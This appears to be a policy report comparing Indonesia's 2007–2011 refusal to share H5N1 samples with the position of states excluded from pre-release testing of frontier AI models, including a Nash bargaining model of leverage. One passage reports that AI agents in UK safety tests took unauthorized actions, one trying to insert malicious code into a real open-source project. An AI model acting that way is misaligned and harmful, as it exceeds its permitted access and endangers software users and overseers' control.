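# Lessons from the pandemic virus-sharing dispute for excluded states' leverage over AI oversight

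## Who tests frontier AI models before release, and what exclusion means

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China, and very few governments can examine the American models before release. Indonesia was once in a somewhat similar position over influenza. It supplied samples of the H5N1 virus to the World Health Organization (WHO) but could not get the vaccines that companies made from such samples. Indonesia stopped sending samples in 2007, and in 2011 WHO's member states adopted an agreement that ties access to pandemic viruses to a share of the benefits. That history raises the question of whether states with no part in AI testing have anything they could use to gain a role.

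### What an evaluation involves

An evaluation is structured testing of a model's dangerous abilities, its behaviour and its safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body founded in 2023, carries out these evaluations. It examines areas including cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

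*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes one of the institute's recent tests, in which three OpenAI models had to find and exploit a way into an imitation company network on their own. The network, called Zero Energy, had a design that had passed a security review, and nobody had planted a way in. The two newest models succeeded. The testers had switched off the cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models are able to do, which is more than an ordinary customer would get from them.

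In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates a model before its release. The developer can then still strengthen the safeguards or delay the launch, and a government that learns of a new danger has some time to prepare. The tester usually needs more access than a customer gets. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give US government testers versions with reduced safeguards or none.

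Testing is itself risky. In July 2026 the UK institute ran 122 tests with internet access and with some of the developers' safeguards turned off, and AI agents took unauthorized actions in 10 of them. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes the worst case, in which an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Developers therefore have security reasons as well as political ones to keep the list of testers short, and any state that asks to join it will have to address them.

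A country that builds no frontier models still has reason to care who tests them before release, mainly because it runs the same software as everyone else. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, a system that many firewalls run on, for 27 years. A ministry in Lima is as exposed to such flaws as one in Washington, and it has less time to react if it first hears of the model on launch day. Time may be short in any case. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

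Where testers work also affects what they think to look for. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Swahili, and a tester in London has no particular reason to check.

### Which governments test, and on what footing

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models to it since 2024, according to The Next Web, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. No statute requires companies to take part, and CAISI cannot block a release.

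The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, keeps this arrangement voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. It calls for a framework in which developers may give the federal government up to 30 days with the most cyber-capable models before other "trusted partners" receive them. The government would also help choose those partners, which is probably the order's most important provision for foreign states because it gives Washington a say in who gets access next.

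The UK institute has no legal right to see a model either. In oral evidence for the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that it had evaluated all the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. He said that no other country outside the United States had such access, and attributed this to the skill the institute had built up by working with the companies. Charlie Maynard, a member of the committee, was more critical, pointing out that the institute had been unable to verify how effective the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was, and that a compressed testing window had left it with only interim results on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed that the testing was inadequate, but he called the access "very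 tenuous".

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first such omission for an Anthropic model. Later that month, it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK until US officials had tested them. The aim was to secure American systems first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior official whose explanation began, "Because they're American companies".

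In October the administration dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan had lobbied for the change. According to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026), he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models but would not promise that the arrangement would last. Britain is the best example of a foreign government gaining access to test models, yet its access depended on a request that the home government (the government of the country where a model's developer is based and regulated) could make and withdraw within weeks.

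Japan may belong on the list too. When Anthropic announced a memorandum with Australia, it wrote that its arrangements with the safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan had included early access and the sharing of technical information. This seems to conflict with Narayan's claim, but both could be true if Japan sees Anthropic's models but not those of all three companies, or if Japan's "early access" does not include a full evaluation.

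Other governments have only memoranda with AI companies. Anthropic promised to share its findings on new capabilities and risks with Australia and conduct joint safety evaluations with it. In June, Singapore and Microsoft agreed to explore ways of testing frontier models (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). In October, Anthropic pledged technical exchanges with the Singapore government on evaluating its models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). Exchanges and joint evaluations can take place before or after a release, so a memorandum alone does not make a government a pre-deployment tester.

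On a strict count, two governments test American frontier models before release, and probably a third. (What China's authorities do with Chinese models is a separate matter.) Every other country is what this report calls an excluded state, meaning that its government has no part in testing frontier AI models before release. The term covers Germany and Brazil as well as Kenya.

### A ladder of inclusion

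Excluded states differ in how much they are involved in testing. The levels named below run from least to most involved.

1. Being told the results of evaluations.
2. Joining joint tests of released models.
3. Using a restricted model for one's own defence.
4. Testing a model before release.
5. Having a say in whether it is released.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic reportedly briefed Australian government agencies about Mythos Preview without letting them use it, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Cyber Daily names the Treasury and the Reserve Bank among the bodies briefed. Canada gets something similar from the UK government. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries share information on frontier risks and will explore coordinated evaluations.

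Any state can read the safety documents that developers publish, which include some of the UK institute's findings, and leave London and Washington to pay for the testing. That may be enough for general trends, but it does not put a state on this rung, because evaluators hold back the parts that would help an attacker. In the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute favours maximum transparency but makes an exception for sensitive material on cyber attacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A finance ministry or power company preparing its defences would want much of that material.

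The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, runs joint testing exercises. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and no member is from Latin America or the Middle East. Kenya took part in an exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). It also joined a later exercise on AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security. The later exercise aimed to improve testing methods, not to rank models, according to the same department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*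 (2025). Membership therefore gives a government practice and contacts that it would need for pre-release testing, but does not give it access to models before release.

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme of restricted access for cyber defence, is the main example of the third rung, and the UK institute's work is the clearest foreign example of the fourth. No foreign government is on the fifth. Narayan agreed when Maynard suggested to him that Britain could not stop a model from being released. The United States did stop two models in June 2026, when it suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through an export-control order. Any country can try to bar a model from its own market, but the model would still be on sale elsewhere, including to people who might use it against that country.

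### Project Glasswing and the difference between using and testing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It had decided that Mythos Preview was too capable for general release, and wrote in the model's system card (its safety document) that a limited set of partners would use it for defensive cyber security instead. The launch announcement named eleven partners, all American: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Another 40 or so organisations that maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In early June Anthropic said that the original group numbered roughly 50 and had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

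That was also when it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, from industries such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's announcement names none of the countries, and the company declined to identify the new participants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The nearest thing to a list comes from an unnamed source of the Financial Times, whose account reached Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* by way of TechCrunch:

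| Region | Countries named |
|---|---|
| Europe | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland |
| Asia | India, Japan, South Korea |
| Oceania | Australia, New Zealand |
| North America | Canada |

The list includes no countries from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or Southeast Asia. It has 14 countries, while Anthropic spoke of more than 15, so at least two are unaccounted for and could come from those regions. That would not change the overall pattern much. TechCrunch describes the countries as friendly to the United States, and Anthropic's launch announcement presented the model's cyber abilities as a reason for "the US and its allies" to keep a decisive lead in AI.

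Glasswing partners use the model to find weaknesses in their own code, whereas pre-deployment testers examine the model itself to learn how dangerous it is and how well its safeguards hold. Partners are typically companies or non-profits, which Anthropic picks for the number of people who depend on their software. Anthropic estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Being chosen may make a bank or power company much safer without giving its government any more information about the next model.

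In September, approved partners were using Mythos 5.1, but the UK institute, which had more testing experience than any other foreign body, had not been allowed to evaluate it.

States also do not move through the levels of access in order. India has organisations in Glasswing, if the Financial Times list is right, but does not belong to the international testing network. Kenya belongs to the network but is not on the list. Australia went from briefings in the spring to access for its cyber defenders in June. This suggests that different gatekeepers control each level and use different criteria. Technical competence seems to matter a good deal in joint testing, while widely used software and good relations with Washington seem to matter more in Glasswing.

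Leverage is the ability to win a concession by threatening to withhold something the other side needs. An excluded state that wants a role in testing may have to use it on the developer and the developer's home government at once. The European Union and India have both negotiated over access to Mythos, from quite different positions. A state could offer or withhold data that developers want, entry to its market, minerals and sites for data centres, and political cooperation. Whether these would win it a place in the testing depends on how much developers in San Francisco or officials in Washington need them, and whether they could get the same thing from somebody else.

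## How Indonesia's refusal to share H5N1 samples unfolded

In 2007, Indonesia withheld its H5N1 samples. Laboratories and vaccine makers abroad were used to getting such samples for free. Since 1952, countries had sent influenza viruses to the Global Influenza Surveillance Network (GISN, now GISRS), a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO. They did this by custom, as no treaty required it, and governments relied on the network's findings when they chose each year's flu vaccine.

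### The path of a sample before 2007

H5N1 is a bird influenza virus that occasionally infects people. In Indonesia, patients with a suspected infection went to one of 100 designated hospitals, where staff took samples and sent them to a reference laboratory in Jakarta (Hong, 2018, *Viral Sovereignty*). The government then sent samples abroad to two laboratories in WHO's network, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Hong Kong University.

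The network centred on WHO's collaborating centres in the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia. They analysed viruses from around the world, and WHO then judged which strains posed the most risk, according to *Indonesia, H5N1, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Irwin, 2010). If a strain seemed to warrant a vaccine, a laboratory prepared a candidate vaccine virus, a version that manufacturers could grow safely in quantity. Companies received these viruses free, developed vaccines from them and sold the vaccines to governments.

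Indonesia earned nothing at any stage. The main buyers were rich countries, which often subsidised the manufacturers as well, according to *The 2011 Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*, an academic study of the dispute. Australia, for example, had arranged to acquire up to 50 million doses from CSL and Sanofi Pasteur if a pandemic came (*Pandemic vaccines*, Medical Journal of Australia). A WHO official called the traditional flu vaccine market a "north-north process" (*Indonesian avian flu stance reveals potential weakness in global system*, Intellectual Property Watch, 2007). There was also far too little vaccine. *International solidarity secures global health* (2008), by Somantri and Siahaan, two Indonesian diplomats in Geneva, cited WHO estimates that the world could make about 400 million doses of ordinary flu vaccine a year and would need at least 6 billion doses in a pandemic.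 About 90% of the capacity was in Europe and North America.

It was much less clear who owned a virus after it left Jakarta. In its March 2005 guidance, WHO had promised that its reference laboratories would not pass viruses outside their network without the supplying country's permission. But countries sent samples without a standard contract, and no document explained exactly what each laboratory was supposed to do. WHO later acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified H5N1 viruses from the network without the supplying countries' consent (Fidler, 2008, *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*). The finished vaccine belonged to the company that made it.

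### From complaint to refusal

Indonesia confirmed its first human H5N1 cases in July 2005. By 16 February 2007 it had 81 cases, second only to Vietnam's 93, and 63 deaths, more than any other country (Fidler, *Indonesia's Decision to Withhold Influenza Virus Samples from the World Health Organization*, 2007).

The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, traced her distrust to an early attempt to buy Tamiflu, an antiviral drug, for Indonesian patients. She found that rich countries with no human cases had bought up the supply, and Indonesia had to rely on stocks shared by Australia and Thailand. *Haggling over viruses* (Elbe, 2010) takes this account from Supari's own book, so it is her version of events, though the shortage was real.

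Indonesian officials gave the government's fuller account in *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (Sedyaningsih, Isfandari, Soendoro and colleagues, 2008), which Supari co-wrote. According to a summary by CIDRAP News, a University of Minnesota news service, in *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008), the trouble began in April 2006, when foreign scientists started presenting analyses of Indonesian viruses at international meetings without asking or telling Indonesia. Others offered Indonesians co-authorship only when a paper was nearly finished. In May 2006 eight members of one family fell ill and seven died, and critics accused Indonesia of keeping the genetic data within a small circle of researchers. The government responded by releasing the data publicly. It also stopped sending samples abroad to confirm cases, but kept supplying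 the CDC for risk assessment and for making vaccine viruses.

Then, in late 2006, a journalist from the Australian Broadcasting Corporation told Supari that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. The company, CSL, had a sound scientific reason to do this, because in August WHO had advised developers to include the type of H5N1 circulating in Indonesia. But Indonesian officials said they had never given permission, according to the news report *Indonesia upsets flu vaccine system, demands Glaxo, Sanofi pay*. Supari said that soon afterwards she ordered the country's laboratories to stop shipping flu viruses to the WHO network.

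Sources disagree about when the halt began. Elbe dates it to December 2006, but the Indonesian officials date the decision to January 2007 and write that specimens went abroad until the end of 2006. On 6 February, David Heymann, a senior WHO official, said that the agency had received no Indonesian viruses since the end of 2006 and had been in talks with the ministry since November (CIDRAP News' *System for global pandemic vaccine development challenged* (2007)). The most likely sequence is that shipments stopped in December, the government settled its policy in January, and the policy became known abroad in February.

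### The Baxter talks and the first promises to resume

On 7 February 2007 Indonesia signed a memorandum with Baxter, an American drug company. The two sides described it differently. Triono Soendoro, the head of Indonesia's health research institute, said in an interview carried by eFeedLink (2007) that the purpose was to avoid buying vaccines "at market price". Indonesia would supply viruses and Baxter would provide vaccine-making expertise. Other organisations could have samples only if they agreed not to pass them to commercial manufacturers. Baxter's announcement said the memorandum was a framework for future talks and gave the company no exclusive access to Indonesian strains. At the signing, an executive said the decision to withhold samples was Indonesia's and was unrelated to the deal (The Irish Times' *Deal to develop bird flu vaccine signed*).

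Baxter's description is the better guide to what the parties had signed, and Soendoro's to what the ministry wanted. The Swedish institute SIPRI later treated the exchange as a concluded agreement and reported that in July 2007 Baxter began trials of a vaccine based on Indonesian strains. Either way, the talks did not settle the larger dispute, because a private supply deal would have helped Indonesia but changed nothing for other poor countries.

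WHO tried to settle the dispute quickly. By Supari's account, in February it offered her a laboratory upgrade and as much vaccine as Indonesia needed. She refused because she did not want to depend on charity and thought countries should receive benefits as a right. On 16 February the two sides issued a joint statement in which Indonesia agreed to resume sharing and WHO agreed to work on fairer access to vaccines. The agreement failed because they disagreed about timing. Heymann hoped for samples within a week or two, but Supari said she would send them only when the new arrangements were in place.

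In late March, officials from about 20 countries with H5N1 outbreaks met in Jakarta. They endorsed a vaccine stockpile for developing countries, and every other delegation agreed to keep sharing its viruses, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO, Indonesia reach accord on virus sharing*. Indonesia said it would resume sharing immediately, but only with four WHO collaborating laboratories (Devex (2007)). Health ministers from 18 Asia-Pacific countries then issued the Jakarta Declaration, in which they called on WHO to arrange better access to pandemic vaccines. Meanwhile, the United States and Japan were providing $18 million to help six developing countries, including Indonesia, make their own vaccines.

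In May Supari told the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, that samples were on their way to Tokyo (eFeedLink's *Indonesia resumes sharing bird flu samples with WHO* (2007)). The three that arrived tested positive for H5N1's genetic material but contained no live virus, as Heymann disclosed in August (CIDRAP News' *WHO: Indonesia's withholding of viruses endangers world* (2007)), so laboratories could not grow the virus from them.

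### Four years of negotiation

On 23 May 2007, after last-minute bargaining, the Assembly adopted a resolution that committed WHO to the timely sharing of viruses and the fair sharing of the resulting benefits. Member states asked WHO's director-general to set up a vaccine stockpile, propose ways to distribute pandemic vaccine at affordable prices, commission a report on patents and convene a group to draft standard terms for sharing viruses. The resolution was not binding, but it put Indonesia's complaint on WHO's agenda for years.

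Officials from 23 countries met in Singapore that summer but failed to agree on the terms. Indonesia announced in August that it would keep withholding samples until at least the next meeting, in November (CIDRAP News' *Indonesia to keep withholding virus samples for now* (2007)). In September it reportedly shared samples from two fatal cases in Bali, without changing its position.

At the November meeting in Geneva, Indonesia insisted that every sample leaving the country come with a Standard Material Transfer Agreement, a contract setting out what the recipient may do with it. Laboratories could use the virus for diagnosis but would need the country of origin's permission for any commercial use, including vaccine production. The United States opposed such contracts, arguing that the benefit-sharing terms would discourage companies from developing new vaccine technology. The meeting ended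 without a deal, but participants provisionally acknowledged that trust in the virus-sharing system had broken down, and they assigned WHO to build a system to track samples.

Indonesia sent 12 samples in February 2008. SIPRI attributes this to assurances that it would have rights to any resulting vaccines. Clinica's *Indonesia shares flu virus samples as crisis persists* instead cites a report in The Guardian that President Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono was reacting to Supari's accusations that the United States was misusing the viruses. Both may have played a part. In May Indonesia promised to put genetic sequences into a new public database, which experts welcomed, though they said they would rather have the viruses (CIDRAP News' *Experts welcome Indonesia's vow to share H5N1 data* (2008)). Irwin writes that Indonesia shared no samples with the network in 2009, even of the H1N1 swine flu that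 caused that year's pandemic.

The talks moved slowly and narrowed in scope. By mid-2008 negotiators had agreed to leave out seasonal flu and cover only H5N1 and other viruses with pandemic potential. This made a deal easier to reach but excluded the vaccines that companies sell every year. In December 2008 Supari told Reuters that the talks had made progress, but not enough to end the boycott (Rondonuwu and Davies 2008, *Indonesia sees progress on bird flu sharing*). She had also told her staff at various points that deadlock was better than compromise.

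The negotiating body disbanded in May 2009 without resolving disputes over the terms on which companies would receive viruses, the sharing of benefits, and patents. A successor group first met formally in May 2010, when delegates from 79 states had four rival proposals for the contract before them. They reached agreement in April 2011, and the Assembly adopted the result in May as the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, more than four years after Indonesia stopped sharing samples.

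### The legal case for withholding

Indonesia argued from sovereignty that a state controls what is in its territory unless it has agreed otherwise, and that it had not agreed to hand over viruses. Fidler found this plausible. The International Health Regulations then in force, WHO's rules on the international spread of disease, dated from 1969 and did not cover influenza or require states to share samples of any kind. Decades of sharing had also not created customary law, which requires states to follow a practice because they believe the law obliges them to.

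This argument was enough to justify a refusal, but Indonesia also claimed that others needed its consent to use the viruses and owed it a share of the proceeds. It based these claims on the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that recognises states' sovereign rights over their biological resources. Under Article 15, national governments control access to genetic resources, and users need the "prior informed consent" of the country providing them, on terms that both sides accept. The treaty's definition of genetic material includes material of "microbial or other origin" that carries units of heredity, which, on the wording alone, seems to cover a flu virus.

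Fidler's objections concern the convention's purpose. Its drafters wanted to help developing countries conserve their biological wealth and to stop foreign companies from profiting from plants and knowledge that local people had cultivated for generations. H5N1 had invaded Indonesia, which had done nothing to nurture it and wanted to get rid of it. Parties to the convention had discussed avian flu as a threat to biodiversity. The virus was useful to humanity mainly because laboratories shared it widely, so letting each country restrict access would reduce the value that the convention's definition refers to.

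These are good reasons to doubt that the drafters had influenza in mind, but they are a weaker response to the complaint about fairness. Irwin cites Stevenson and Cooper, who thought Indonesia's claim was within the spirit of the convention because it exposed who gained from vaccines and who did not. The 2007 resolution also helped Indonesia politically, because its preamble recognises states' sovereign right over their biological resources.

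Indonesia's argument from WHO's 2005 guidance was the most awkward for WHO to answer. WHO had written the guidance, though it was not a treaty, and CSL's use of an Indonesian virus without Indonesia's permission was hard to reconcile with it.

### The case against, under the International Health Regulations

Indonesia's critics relied on the International Health Regulations, as revised in 2005. These require a state to give WHO timely and detailed "public health information" about any event that may become an international emergency. In May 2007, the US delegation told the World Health Assembly that this requirement covered virus samples, which states had to share "without preconditions". Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, said that countries withholding H5N1 would be failing to comply with the regulations.

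The argument had a timing problem, because the regulations came into force only on 15 June 2007, about six months after the halt. Fidler points out that a state which has accepted a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose before it takes effect, and Indonesia had not objected by the December 2006 deadline. When Indonesia renewed its refusal in August, the regulations were in force, and its defence depended on what they required.

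The regulations never expressly require samples. Those who read the duty into them argued that nobody can assess the risk from a virus without examining it, and pointed out that in 2006 the Assembly had urged states to send biological materials as part of complying early. The opposing reading is closer to the text. "Information" ordinarily means facts, and the regulations' examples of it, such as laboratory results and numbers of deaths, are all facts. The only article that mentions biological substances is about helping to transport them. Negotiators considered a duty to provide "materials and samples" after a suspected deliberate release, but dropped it. Even the 2006 resolution refers to "information and relevant biological materials", which suggests that the two are separate.

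In February 2007 Fidler concluded that withholding samples would not violate the regulations. By January 2008 he gave the critics more credit, setting out both readings and treating the question as unresolved. He also noticed that even the critics' reading covered only samples for risk assessment, meaning surveillance, and left WHO and its members free to negotiate over vaccines made from them. The contract Indonesia proposed in November 2007 similarly separated diagnosis from commercial use, so the legal positions were perhaps closer than the rhetoric suggested.

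Nobody formally tested whether Indonesia was legally obliged to share the viruses. According to Irwin, neither WHO's secretariat nor the member states wanted the new regulations to be used first to punish a member, and some may have held back out of sympathy. Fidler thought neither side had an interest in a definite answer. Because Indonesia had the viruses, those who needed them had to bargain with it whatever the law required.

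### "Viral sovereignty" and the charge of endangering everyone

The former US ambassador Richard Holbrooke and the health writer Laurie Garrett brought the phrase "viral sovereignty" to a wide public in 2008. In Project Syndicate's *When “Sovereignty” Risks Global Health*, Holbrooke and Garrett (2008) called it a dangerous idea and the refusal to share potentially pandemic viruses "morally reprehensible". They argued mainly that a strain able to spread between people could emerge unnoticed if outsiders had no samples. Genetic sequences could not replace samples, they said, because nobody could check the sequences or make a vaccine without the virus itself. They added that if countries had claimed HIV in the same way 25 years earlier, scientists would have had no central collections on which to test drugs. They also thought it absurd to claim ownership of a virus that migrating birds carry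 across borders.

Makarim Wibisono, a former Indonesian ambassador to the UN, replied to Holbrooke and Garrett within weeks. In *The responsible virus and sharing benefits*, Wibisono (2008) argued that states had always exercised sovereignty over plants, insects and birds, even though these also cross borders. Holbrooke and Garrett had written that drug companies had pledged not to exploit the genetic data. Wibisono answered that companies had filed patent claims covering hundreds of H5N1 sequences, and that one vaccine based on a Vietnamese strain was already licensed. He also wrote that Indonesia had repeatedly offered more samples under a fair contract.

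Somantri and Siahaan accepted the phrase but gave it a milder meaning, that a country had the right to decide whether its own laboratories or others would study a virus, to know where samples went and to share in the benefits. They compared the existing system to borrowing a bicycle, repainting it and selling it back to its owner at a higher price. They also denied that the world was in danger, arguing that Indonesia had opened a high-security laboratory in January 2007 and could assess the risk itself.

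That last claim is weak. An Indonesian laboratory could watch the virus for dangerous changes, but without samples, foreign scientists could not check its work and manufacturers could not match their vaccines to the virus. Heymann pointed out that withholding samples put Indonesians at risk too, because vaccines would lack what was needed to protect against the strains infecting them.

Holbrooke and Garrett also overreached when they wrote that since 2005 Indonesia had shared samples from only two of more than 135 infected people. This conflicts with the Indonesian officials' account that all specimens went abroad until the end of 2006, and may actually describe the period after the halt. Holbrooke and Garrett's complaint about late notification was better founded. The new regulations require governments to report human cases of a new flu subtype, and in June 2008 Supari had said that her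 ministry would stop sending prompt notices (CIDRAP News' *Indonesia quits offering prompt notice of H5N1 cases*). Wibisono's assurance two months later that Indonesia was still sharing outbreak information is hard to reconcile with her statement.

### Politics at home

Supari's motives were also disputed in Jakarta. The president backed her at the time, and she was popular, but Elbe reports that some officials whom the researcher Paul Forster interviewed in 2008 thought she was using the issue to distract from other failures. Some pointed out that standing up to the West appealed to nationalist and Islamist parties, and others complained that the dispute was crowding out the ministry's other work. Supari also accused the United States, without good evidence, of potentially turning the viruses into biological weapons, which made it easier for foreign critics to dismiss the rest of her case.

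In *Avian influenza, ‘viral sovereignty’, and the politics of health security in Indonesia*, Hameiri (2014) questions a common explanation of the refusal, that Southeast Asian governments guard their sovereignty at almost any cost. He argues that they invoke it selectively. One domestic reason for Indonesia to do so may have been the weakness of its national health ministry. According to SIPRI, more than 400 local districts ran their own health and agricultural services with little central control. Claiming that viruses belonged to the nation could have strengthened the ministry's position.

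Domestic politics may explain the dispute's timing and tone better than its length. Endang Rahayu Sedyaningsih, lead author of the officials' 2008 article, succeeded Supari in October 2009. In one of her first statements as minister, she said that Indonesia would not resume sharing samples until there was an international agreement on their transfer (Taipei Times (2009)).

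## Why withholding gave Indonesia bargaining power

Indonesia's bargaining power depended on how badly richer states needed its samples, how well they could manage without them, and how much withholding them hurt Indonesia. A standard economic formula combines these quantities and makes it easier to see which mattered most.

### The bargaining formula

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for dividing the gains from a deal between two parties. Each party's gain is what the deal gives it beyond its outside option, which is what it would have without a deal. Nash's rule picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two gains. If the parties can transfer value freely, for example by paying money, the rule splits the total gain equally.

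Suppose that a state supplies an input, such as virus samples, which is worth V to the other side. If the state withholds it, the other side can replace a share s of that value from elsewhere and is left with sV. Withholding costs the state c, so it is left with −c. Under a deal, the state resumes supply and receives a concession worth x. The size of the concession follows in three lines:

1. The other side gains (V − x) − sV, which is (1 − s)V − x.
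2. The supplier gains x − (−c), which is x + c.
3. Setting the two gains equal gives x = ½[(1 − s)V − c].

The numbers in this table are purely illustrative.

| Situation | V | s | c | Concession x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier, hard to replace | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 40 |
| One supplier, easy to replace | 100 | 0.8 | 10 | 5 |
| One of five interchangeable suppliers, acting alone | 100 | 0.9 | 10 | 0 |
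| All five suppliers acting together | 100 | 0 | 50 | 25 |

Raising s from 0.1 to 0.8 cuts the concession from 40 to 5, although the other side values the input just as highly, because the concession depends on (1 − s)V, the loss that the other side cannot make good. The supplier's own loss, c, reduces the concession because it makes the supplier want the standoff to end too. If c is greater than (1 − s)V, x is negative, which in the model means that the supplier would give something up for permission to resume. In practice it would just resume, so it has no leverage.

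None of the five interchangeable suppliers gains anything by withholding alone, because the other four can cover nearly everything it withholds. If all five withhold together, they gain 25, or 5 each if they share it equally. But the alliance is fragile. If only four withhold and the fifth can meet at least 60% of the need, the four lose 40 in total and get nothing in return. The other side therefore has good reason to offer one member a private deal.

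Nobody can put real values on V or c for H5N1. The formula is mainly useful for showing which way each of them pushes.

### What rich states feared

Rich states wanted the samples as protection against a pandemic that might never happen. The flu pandemic of 1918–19 killed an estimated 40 to 100 million people, and Raveché's *International public health diplomacy and the global surveillance of avian influenza* cites models in which an avian flu pandemic could kill more than 100 million. By the end of 2007, 213 of the 346 people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, though the true fatality rate was unknown because some cases went unreported. People had no immunity to the virus, and WHO had judged in 2005 that H5N1 met every condition for a pandemic except efficient spread between people. The Indonesian family cluster of May 2006 looked like a possible step toward such spread.

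H5N1 was also the first virus for which governments considered producing and stockpiling a vaccine before a pandemic began, according to *The WHO global influenza surveillance and response system (GISRS)*. A government that spends heavily on a stockpile wants the vaccine to match the virus.

V was therefore high in 2007, but it depended on fear, and fear of a pandemic can fade if none arrives.

### Why the samples were hard to replace

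Raveché explains that a vaccine must be based on the most current strain to protect people. Indonesia was not the only possible source of samples, however. Irwin points out that virus samples do not usually differ radically between neighbouring countries, so Thai or Vietnamese viruses could in principle have partly replaced Indonesia's.

By 2007, however, Indonesia's neighbours had few human cases to sample. Thailand had 17 in 2004 and none in 2007. Vietnam had 61 in 2005, none in 2006 and 8 in 2007. Indonesia had 41 of the world's 83 cases in 2007, while the rest of Southeast Asia had 12. Egypt came second with 23, but Egyptian samples were a poor guide to the virus in Java.

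Foreign laboratories also had the Indonesian viruses they had received before the halt. So s was probably quite high at the beginning of 2007, and the refusal threatened future supplies more than existing work.

The stock lost value because influenza viruses keep changing. They accumulate small mutations that help them escape the immune system, a process called antigenic drift. Two influenza viruses that infect the same animal can also exchange whole gene segments and produce a new strain. Pigs are a likely host for this exchange, and in much of Asia they live close to poultry and people. Laboratories in WHO's network therefore analysed new viruses every year, mostly from Asia, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*. This recurring need was very important to Indonesia's position, because if the laboratories had needed only one sample, Indonesia would have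 lost its leverage by delivering it.

Genetic sequences could only partly substitute for virus samples. Irwin notes that scientists could not reliably predict from sequences alone how the virus would evolve. When Indonesia agreed in May 2008 to put sequences into the new public database, GISAID, it gave away some of what it was withholding, but on better terms than before, because users had to consult whoever had uploaded the data before publishing or making patent agreements. That spring Indonesia also banned a US Navy medical unit that had analysed samples in Jakarta for decades, closing another way for Americans to study Indonesian viruses.

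The 2009 swine flu pandemic offers a rough check on how much substitutes matter. Indonesia withheld H1N1 samples too, but the virus was spreading around the world, and WHO's collaborating centres passed it to the laboratories that prepare vaccine viruses within days of receiving it, according to *Pandemic Influenza Vaccines*. V was higher than it had ever been for H5N1 because a pandemic was under way, but s was close to 1, so Indonesia's refusal was worth almost nothing.

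### What Indonesia risked

By withholding samples, Indonesia risked getting poorly matched vaccines, as Heymann had warned, and losing outside analysis of a virus that was killing about four in five of the country's known patients. But Indonesia expected to get very little pandemic vaccine in any case, so a worse vaccine was a smaller loss to it than to countries that expected to be supplied first. The unfairness that Supari complained about therefore reduced what Indonesia had to lose by withholding.

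In Indonesia's view, the talks with Baxter meant it had even less to lose by withholding virus samples, because it had another possible customer and could wait. Supari described Baxter as the only company offering to make a human vaccine for the specific Indonesian strain.

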